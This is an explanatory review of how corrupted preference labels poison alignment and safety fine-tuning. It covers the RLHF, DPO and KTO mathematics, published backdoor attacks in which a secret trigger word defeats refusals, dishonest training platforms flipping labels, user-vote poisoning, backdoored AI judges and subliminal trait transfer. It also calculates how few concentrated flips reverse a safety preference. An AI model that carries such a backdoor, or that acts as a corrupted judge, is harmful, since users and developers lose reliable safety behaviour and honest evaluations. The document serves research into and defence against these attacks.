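# How Corrupted Annotations Pass into Alignment Training and Safety Fine-Tuning

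## How do human judgements become a model's behaviour, and what counts as poisoning them?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text in a very large body of writing. This makes the model fluent, but not helpful or safe. It may answer a question with more questions, or assist with a crime when asked. To make it helpful and safe, developers train it further on examples that people have written or judged, a stage usually called alignment training or post-training.

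Annotators, who may be people or AI systems used in their place, make small judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether the model should have refused a request. How the finished model answers and refuses requests depends on tens of thousands of these judgements. Some will be wrong, but data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. Annotations are an attractive target because corrupting a few of them can affect how the model treats requests that no annotator saw.

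### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest published accounts of the process. It covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and describes a team of about 40 contractors and three stages of training. One of its example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

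In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator writes a good answer to a prompt and the developers train the model to imitate it. If x is the prompt, y is the example answer and π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y in reply to x, then SFT minimises −log π(y|x) averaged over all the examples, which makes the example answers more probable. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

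Next the model writes several answers to the career prompt, and an annotator compares them. In the simplest case, the annotator compares two answers, a and b, and marks a as better. The resulting record (one prompt, two answers and a label) is called a preference pair. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so one careless or malicious ranking produces several bad records.

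A label saying that a beats b is not yet something a model can maximise. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects those scores to the labels:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

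Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises this loss:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the answer the annotator marked as better (the winner), y_l is the other answer (the loser), and E is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset. The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's. No term in the loss measures the quality of either answer, so a wrong label pushes the worse answer's score up and the better answer's score down.

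The third stage trains the language model against these scores. In this setting researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy writes a fresh answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure, reward model included, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is:

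maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The average now runs over prompts x and the answers y that the policy π generates for them. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref.

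The objective penalises the policy for drifting too far from the reference model because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. The paper also gives the exact solution to the objective, in which the best policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Lowering β, the strength of the penalty, therefore amplifies errors in the reward. If the reward model scores one answer 0.2 points too high, the error multiplies the odds of that answer, relative to its rivals, by about 1.2 at β = 1 and by about 7.4 at β = 0.1.

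InstructGPT's PPO stage used roughly 31,000 prompts, none of which had human labels. The annotators' earlier judgements, good and bad, affected this stage only through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, expected this to make RLHF harder to poison than SFT, because an attacker who labels data cannot choose or label the answers that the policy later generates.

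### Other uses of the same labels

The training stages have changed less than the models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes SFT followed by preference learning, but PPO is now only one of several methods for the second stage.

Best-of-N replaces reinforcement learning with selection. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers. They ran this cycle three times. As in reinforcement learning, the annotations influence the policy through the reward model.

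DPO, or direct preference optimisation, does away with it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above also works in reverse: given a policy, one can recover the reward it would be optimal for, namely β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the recovered reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the policy itself:

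L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not need pairs, because each record is one answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose account of gains and losses inspired it. Let r stand for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and z₀ for an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference. Training raises σ(β(r − z₀)) for answers with a thumbs-up and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for answers with a thumbs-down. Existing preference data convert easily, if crudely, by giving each winner a thumbs-up and each loser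 a thumbs-down, so n pairs become 2n records.

Because the logistic curve is flat at both ends, an answer marked desirable contributes almost nothing to KTO training once the policy gives it a very low probability. KTO may therefore ignore some mislabelled records, but it may also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn. If most annotators prefer one answer but the reference model favours the other strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy can still favour the minority's choice, whereas a KTO update at its default settings moves towards the majority's. Both points are theoretical results about noisy feedback, not tests against an attacker.

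Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods with different data. For SFT, the data pair harmful requests with refusals, and also include harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, trained on 4,500 refusals and 20,000 general instructions with answers. For preference data, an annotator tries to get the model to produce something harmful and marks the less harmful of two replies as better. The AI company Anthropic collected a widely used public dataset this way. Rando and Tramèr note that a single annotator both wrote the prompt and ranked the replies for each record.

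### Three kinds of bad label

Some bad labels are plain mistakes. People misread, lose interest or run short of time, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that paying per example rewards cutting corners. It is hard to say how common such errors are, because annotators can disagree without either being wrong. InstructGPT's annotators had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must reflect honest differences of taste. Mistakes are also spread unevenly across a dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat the chance of a flipped preference as varying from example to example, as one would expect if close calls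 go wrong more often than easy ones. Still, errors with no consistent direction tend to offset one another as the dataset grows.

A bias that many annotators share does not average out. Casper and colleagues note that annotators told to avoid certain content may come to prefer evasive answers, and that people tend to reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Their clearest example comes from robotics, where researchers were training a simulated hand to grasp an object and the evaluators saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. Every evaluator with that view would have made the same mistake, so hiring more of them would only have reinforced the error in the reward model.

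Of the three, only deliberate corruption counts as poisoning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes untargeted annotation noise from the work of an attacker, who chooses which labels to corrupt in order to steer training towards a policy picked in advance.

A single record rarely shows why its label is wrong. An annotator who prefers a smooth but false answer to a hesitant, true one may have been in a hurry, may like smooth answers as most people do, or may be corrupting the data on someone else's behalf. The stored label is the same in each case, and training treats it the same way. The three causes differ in the patterns they leave across many records and in how far better management could help. Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes and malicious annotators as problems that better practice could reduce,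 but they class the gap between what people approve of and what is good as a limit of RLHF itself.

### What the attacker changes, and where it shows

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes two common forms of attack on preference data. In a label flip, the attacker swaps which answer in an existing preference pair counts as better. The prompts, answers and dataset size stay the same, so the attacker can only choose which pairs to flip. In an injection, the attacker adds new records and can write their contents. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 3,500 pairs into a set of 349,000, with answers that a language model had written to resemble the genuine ones.

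Real attacks do not always fit a single category. Rando and Tramèr imagined an annotator who submits new prompts, but they simulated this by altering the prompts of existing conversations and flipping their labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for attacks that change both inputs and labels, and places most backdoors in it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator ends each harmful request with a secret word and marks the more harmful reply as better. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual unless they contain the secret word. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group in a flattering or hostile way without a trigger. Any user might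 encounter this change, which makes it useful for propaganda or advertising but also gives more people a chance to notice it.

Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on test data without the trigger. An attacker wants to raise the attack success rate without changing clean accuracy.

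Reported poisoning rates (the corrupted share of a dataset) need careful reading because they depend on which examples are included in the total. Sanderson and colleagues include only the refusal examples, so a 2% rate in their setup means 90 corrupted records, which is less than 0.4% of all the SFT data.

### From image classifiers to preferences

Poisoning is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing it in 2006, in work on simple anomaly detectors. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) extended it to a standard classifier of the time, which separates two classes with a boundary. In sample runs on handwritten digits, adding one carefully constructed point to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An increase that large is easy to notice. Backdoors, which reached image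 classifiers in 2017, are harder to notice because they leave accuracy on normal inputs nearly unchanged. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on normal images. The attacker in that paper ran the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that access to the data was enough. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

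In all of that work, the labels could be checked against a correct answer. Anyone who doubted that an image showed a stop sign could look at it. A preference label records an annotator's opinion, and a second annotator's disagreement doesn't prove it wrong. The correct label can even change within a project if the instructions change. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user where aims conflicted, but for the final evaluations it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. The same two answers could therefore have correctly received opposite labels at the two stages.

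Some pairs do have something close to a correct answer, as when only one response gets the arithmetic right, or when one explains how to hurt people and the other declines. A label that marks the dangerous response as the more harmless one is wrong by any reading of the instructions, and a reviewer who happened to open that record would see the error. Bad labels are hardest to spot when both responses are acceptable and the choice is a matter of judgement, which is where Baumgärtner and colleagues placed their poisoned pairs. Accuracy figures are little help there. InstructGPT's reward models, trained on data that nobody is known to have attacked, matched the choices of the annotators they had learned from only about 72% of the time, so a reward model's disagreement with a quarter of its labels is not, on that evidence, a sign of tampering.

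## Who can put corrupted labels into the data, and has it happened?

An attacker who wants to pass off corrupted labels as ordinary disagreement first needs access to the data. Many people and some AI systems have some access, but they differ in which parts of a record they control and how many records they can reach.

| Source | Controls the prompt? | Controls the answers? | Controls the label? | Reach |
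|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who writes prompts and ranks answers | Yes | No, a model writes them | Yes | Their own records |
| Annotator who only ranks | No | No | Yes | The records they receive |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | The records they add, if a developer uses them |
| Platform that runs the training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every record |
| Ordinary user | Yes | No, the model writes them | Yes, by voting | Their own chats, if the developer trains on them |
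| AI system that labels | No | No | Yes | Every record it judges |

### Annotators and contributors

An annotator who both writes the prompt and ranks the answers, as in Anthropic's public dataset, can plant the kind of backdoor that Rando and Tramèr tested. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this way of collecting data as a realistic opening for a malicious, anonymous annotator. They also note that the annotator's power is limited because someone else decides which records go into the final training set.

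An annotator who only ranks answers cannot plant a trigger word. They can still consistently favour one kind of answer, or favour it only on a certain topic, but then they must wait for prompts on that topic. An annotator's influence also depends on the size of the team. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, so an equal share of the work would have given each one control of 2.5% of the labels. OpenAI's projects have since grown and can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document reported by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. An equal share among ten thousand people is 0.01%, although a contractor with a rare specialism might label a large part of the data in that field.

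Someone who contributes to a public dataset can write the whole record, including the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues' 3,500 injected pairs required this kind of access. The contributor can't control whether a developer filters the dataset or uses it at all. Tong and colleagues also describe a weaker position, in which a person posts text on a website and hopes a developer will collect it. That person controls the text but has to guess what label it will get.

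Published attacks often assume more access than any of these people would have. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) criticize earlier work for this, because much of it gives the attacker access to the entire preference dataset. They then describe an attacker who could realistically have that access.

### Platforms that run the training

Many people who fine-tune models with RLHF use software that somebody else wrote. TRL, an open-source library, had passed 8 million downloads by early 2025. Entezami and Naseh asked what a dishonest platform could do to its users.

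In this design, the platform runs a classifier over the customer's preference data to look for a topic the attacker cares about. If the topic is absent, the platform trains the model with the labels unchanged, so most customers would never see anything wrong. If the topic is present, the platform flips the labels on some or all of the matching pairs, then trains the reward model and the policy as usual.

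Entezami and Naseh tested the case of a customer who wants a model to produce less hate speech. They took 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's public data, a quarter of which (about 1,550) contained hate speech according to their classifier. Flipping all of the hate-speech pairs lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of another, built on GPT-2, from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs, or about 6% of the whole dataset, lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.1 and 1.0 points. A customer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss a change that small.

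They then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO. An untampered reward model tended to score the resulting answers lower, especially when the platform had flipped every hate-speech pair. This evidence is fairly thin because all the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, the shift in scores varied between models, and the scoring reward model matched human labels only about two times in three. Entezami and Naseh say that a large human evaluation would be more reliable.

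The experiment is more useful for describing the access a platform has. Unlike any annotator or user, a platform can read every record before choosing which to corrupt. Customers could in principle inspect open-source code, or compare the data they supplied with the data used in the training run. Entezami and Naseh doubt that many would manage it, since people choose these tools partly to avoid dealing with the details.

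### Users who can only prompt and vote

Chatbot users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and developers train on these votes, as OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy episode showed. People often think this is safe because everyone else's votes should outweigh any one person's, and because a vote can only reinforce something the model has already written.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) challenges both. The attacker has no special access and can only write prompts and vote on the replies. This is enough because a suitable prompt can lead a model to state a falsehood it would never volunteer, and the attacker can then vote for it. The training data show only that a user liked an answer.

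The attack needs a prompt that yields the false statement sometimes but not always. If the model almost never produces the statement, the attacker has almost nothing to upvote. If the model always produces it, an upvote changes very little because the probability is already close to 1. Suppose the prompt yields the false statement in a fraction p of attempts, and each upvote raises the model's log-odds of producing it by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average increase per attempt is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero at both extremes and largest at p = 0.5.

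Hillel and colleagues looked for prompts that made the false statement about as likely as the ordinary one. GPT-5 gave the false version in 43% of trials. Among smaller open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave it in 47% and Zephyr 7B in 68%.

Other users are unlikely to type the attacker's odd prompt, so the votes matter only if they also change the model's answers to normal questions. They can do so because the model uses the same weights for both. The attacker can also make the prompt more like a normal question by including the question that ordinary users will ask.

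The main experiment trained Zephyr with KTO, which learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. Of the 2,000 training records, 200 simulated the attacker's conversations and 1,800 came from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The attacker wanted the model to treat a nonexistent animal as real. Before training, the model chose the false description over a denial in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, and in 65% when the attacker's prompts had included the target question. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

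False financial news was easier to plant. The share of multiple-choice answers that endorsed it rose from 34% to about 81%, and was still 73% when only about 1% of the records were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the dataset, though researchers still dispute this.

These figures overstate what an ordinary user would see. A two-option question already contains the false statement, so a modest shift in probability can change the model's choice. Hillel and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, and the model mostly did not mention the invented animals or false news. With 1,000 to 5,000 training records, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, it gave the same kind of answer as before training. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the false content.

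The exception was insecure code, where the attacker voted for programs that switch off a standard security check when they connect to a website. With 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write such code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. Inventing an animal meant overriding what the model had learned in its original training. If they are right, voting is a fairly good way to bring out bad behaviour that a model has already learned, but a poor way to teach it new falsehoods.

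Another of their tests measures how much the attacker's limited access weakens the attack. They let the attacker write the records directly, with plain questions and false answers, and kept the dataset at 2,000 records with 10% poisoned. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Controlling the answers therefore helps the attacker somewhat on multiple-choice questions and a great deal on open-ended ones, where the damage would be done.

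The attack also depended heavily on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, the figure for multiple-choice questions was 11%, and the false content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether 11% is the rate or the increase over the original model, but either way it is far below the 51% or 65% under KTO. Their claim that the effects were comparable under the two methods is therefore hard to accept.

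One determined person could easily cast two hundred votes, but it's unclear whether those votes would survive in a real product. The training records simulated an attacker's history, the models were small and open, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Developers might also easily notice two hundred strange and very similar conversations from one account.

Users may also be able to corrupt the data through their prompts. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024), which Entezami and Naseh summarise, describes users who put trigger words in their prompts so that the preference data a developer later collects from those conversations carries a backdoor.

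### AI systems as annotators

Developers increasingly use a language model, usually called a judge, to compare responses because it is faster and cheaper than a person. A human annotator sees a small part of the data, but a single judge may label all of it, so anyone who corrupts the judge can influence every label without editing the dataset directly.

Tong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge model to grade answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data so that answers containing a trigger would earn top marks. They then had the judge grade a model that always produced the trigger. An attacker who could supply text but not choose the grades raised that model's score by about 20%. An attacker who could also choose the grades and pick which records to corrupt raised it from 1.5 to 4.9. Poisoning 10% of the training data for another judge, which screens prompts for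 toxic content, caused it to pass more than 80% of the toxic ones.

These experiments measured the judge's verdicts, not the behaviour of a model trained on them. Tong and colleagues were mainly worried about rigged evaluations, such as public leaderboards. The same judge could also supply preference labels, and if a policy happened to produce the trigger during training, the reward would strongly reinforce its use. How often this would happen is unknown, because the policy must produce the trigger by chance before it can be rewarded for it.

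A backdoored judge gives marks that look wrong to anyone who reads the answers. Some researchers worry that a judge could also pass on a trait through labels that seem unrelated to it, which would be harder to notice.

The idea began with generated text rather than labels. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes came to prefer cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model. The same paper disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation),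 a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the effect comes from LoRA, it may not arise when developers train the whole model.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, adapted the experiment to test labels. An unbiased model wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. Magistrali and colleagues calculated how much more probable each continuation became when the judge had those instructions, rather than asking it which was better. They marked the continuation with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser. The judge wrote none of the training text, so its only influence was through the choice of winners and losers.

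They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with every label flipped, then asked both for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions. The model with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other model did in 96% of the questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52%, about chance, for pandas. Running the process a second time made the effect stronger for models trained by SFT on the winning answers and weaker for those trained with DPO.

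Most real judges read two answers and name the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues switched to a judge of this sort, they no longer found the effect. For all three animals, the model with the original labels usually gave the judge's favourite a lower probability than its twin did. A judge with a more deeply trained bias passed on its preference more successfully for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. A hidden trait can evidently pass through preference labels under favourable conditions, but there is little evidence that it does so under the usual ones.

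Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied numerical scores using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. The policy wrote lists of numbers or made-up words. The judge, which preferred one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. Kim and Choi compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal, and found that the preference had passed to the policy in 17 of 48 settings. In two of those settings, the transfer disappeared when they removed the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which is good evidence that the scores transmitted the preference.

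The effects were small. In the settings where the preference transferred, the odds of one animal's name over the other differed between the two runs by roughly 2% to 18%. The change rarely affected the model's actual answers. Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, which matter more for safety than a preference for elephants. By the end of training, the policy had shifted in 6 of 12 settings, but in two of those it shifted away from the judge's preference. The largest change in its estimated choices was about one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge belonged to a different model family or was a larger model.

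Subliminal transfer wouldn't appeal much to an attacker, because anyone who controls a judge can make it rate bad answers higher, which is more direct and far more powerful. It is more worrying as an accident, since a developer might use a judge with a flaw that nobody has noticed, and reading the judge's labels wouldn't reveal it.

### What has happened in practice

A coding mistake inverted the feedback in one case at a major developer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone when a software change reversed the sign of the reward. The model therefore learned to write the text that people would rate lowest. Such an error would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural English.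 Annotators had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

No label was wrong in this case, but the bug had roughly the same effect as flipping every label. Swapping every winner and loser reverses every score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the best-fitting reward model is the original one with its sign changed. The incident is therefore a real example of roughly what the most extreme label attack would do. It also suggests that careful instructions about what to avoid can lead a model to produce exactly that when training is reversed. It can't show what happens when only a few labels are wrong.

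The same project also had a more ordinary problem with bad labels. The researchers wanted accurate summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and collected 60,000 human judgements for each. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these copies to summaries written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that annotators in a hurry had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." New labels went into training almost at once, so by the time a quality check identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work.

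Data workers still commonly complain about time pressure. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Among those whose tasks had an expected completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The union has an interest in the findings, and the survey covers several kinds of data work, including rating search results. Still, one would expect careless labels under these conditions.

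Some annotators now use AI to do their work. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. A week later, Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, which the rules forbid. One contractor said this happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies some of these contractors, confirmed that it removes people from a project when it catches them using AI.

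These contractors seem to have wanted to save effort, not to change the model, so this was not poisoning. It may still matter, because a developer that pays for human judgement and unknowingly gets a chatbot's is relying on an AI annotator that it did not choose and can't examine. If many contractors use the same chatbot, their labels will also share its biases. Nobody has published a measurement of how many labels this involved or how it affected OpenAI's models.

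As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a major AI developer's annotations. The closest is a claim by an anonymous contractor, who told Cox that they had worked on models for various AI companies and had sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times picked at random. Cox doesn't name the companies, and nothing in the article independently confirms the account. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the same material.

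The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that deliberate poisoning is rare. Developers seldom release the preference data behind their main products, so outsiders have little to check, and labels alone rarely reveal a motive. In this instance, the intention became public only because the contractor told a journalist.

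## What does a wrong label do to a reward model?

The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging training doubted that labels picked at random made much difference, and was roughly right. Deliberately wrong labels can do far more damage if they are concentrated on one subject rather than spread across the dataset.

### Flips scattered at random

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, and each label then has a probability ε of flipping, whatever it was. A label in the finished dataset favours a if it started that way and survived, or if it started the other way and flipped. The probability of this is

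(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use the same formula for any problem with two possible labels. With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the share favouring a becomes 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that fits a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85.

Subtracting one half from the new share leaves (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The multiplier is positive for any ε below one half, so the answer that had the majority keeps it. The score gap shrinks most when preferences are nearly unanimous. If 99% of annotators prefer a, flipping 10% of the labels cuts the gap from 4.60 to 2.11.

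That result assumes many labels. With only n labels, the observed share typically differs from the true share by up to about 1/(2√n), and this error matters more as a's lead shrinks. Keeping the same reliability requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, a factor that grows slowly at first and then very fast as ε rises toward 1/2.

| Share of labels flipped | Share still favouring a | Score gap | Labels needed for the same reliability |
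|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 1× |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 | 25× |
| 45% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 100× |

The result also assumes a reward model flexible enough to fit each pair's score gap separately. Without that flexibility, even light random noise can in principle ruin training. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio, who constructed a dataset on which standard training of a linear model does no better than guessing when labels are randomly flipped at any rate above zero. That dataset is a worst case, and experiments on real preference data give results much closer to those in the table.

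Gao, Alon and Metzler ran one of the early tests in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They took an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of correct labels, corrupted a chosen share of those labels, and trained a smaller model on the result with DPO. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer outscored the original model's. Each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

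Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested reward models directly, using four public datasets and four base models. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, so the paper overstates their robustness when it describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. At the low end, a model that had been right 70% of the time would be right about 55% of the time, not far above chance. Shen et al. explain that the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5 instead of reversing, which matches the derivation.

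In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 public preference pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank faster. It halved at about 16% flips for the 86-million-parameter model and at about 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model. As flips approached 50%, confident correct predictions disappeared, but confident wrong ones did not become more common.

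Larger reward models don't always handle wrong labels better. The larger model did in Wu's experiment, but Shen and colleagues saw their biggest loss in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same Anthropic data.

Noise can also leave a reward model with a bias that nobody put into the labels, an effect the formula doesn't predict. Wu found that as the real signal weakened, the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped.

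Of these experiments, only Gao and colleagues' started from perfect data, because it defined its own correct labels. Ordinary preference data has an estimated error rate of 20–40%. The combined effect of existing errors and added random flips is the product of their multipliers (1 − 2ε). If 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping another 10% at random gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which corresponds to an overall error rate of 30%, not 35%, because some of the new flips correct old mistakes.

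A reward model's safety judgements may be among the last to degrade as label noise increases. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model after replacing some labels with arbitrary ones, which is milder than flipping them because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by chance. The model scored 0.804 on a standard test of reward models with a quarter of the labels arbitrary, and 0.757 with half. Scores on the safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 at every noise level short of complete randomness. The paper suggests that safety preferences carry a clearer signal.

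### Flips gathered on one subject

Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons on a single subject, each between a safe answer and an unsafe one, and 75 of the labels favour the safe answer, giving it a lead of 50. Flipping one of those 75 labels cuts the lead by two, because the safe answer loses a vote and the unsafe answer gains one. After 26 flips the count is 49 to 51, and the reward model that best fits the data scores the unsafe answer higher.

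An attacker who can only add records needs more of them than one who can flip labels, because each new record cuts the lead by one and each flip cuts it by two. Adding 51 records favouring the unsafe answer makes the count 76 to 75 in its favour. The difference widens if the attacker wants more than a bare majority. Making the unsafe answer a 75% favourite takes 50 flips or 200 new records.

In a dataset of 42,500 pairs, 26 records are 0.06%. If the 26 flips were spread at random across the dataset, there would be only about a 6% chance that even one landed on this subject. The poisoning rate is the same either way, but only the concentrated flips change which answer the reward model scores higher.

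*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls label noise "class-preserving" if, for every input, the most likely label remains the same after the noise. Random flips at a rate below 50% always meet this condition. The 26 concentrated flips violate it on one subject, even though they change less than 0.1% of the dataset. The dishonest platform that Entezami and Naseh imagined would do the same.

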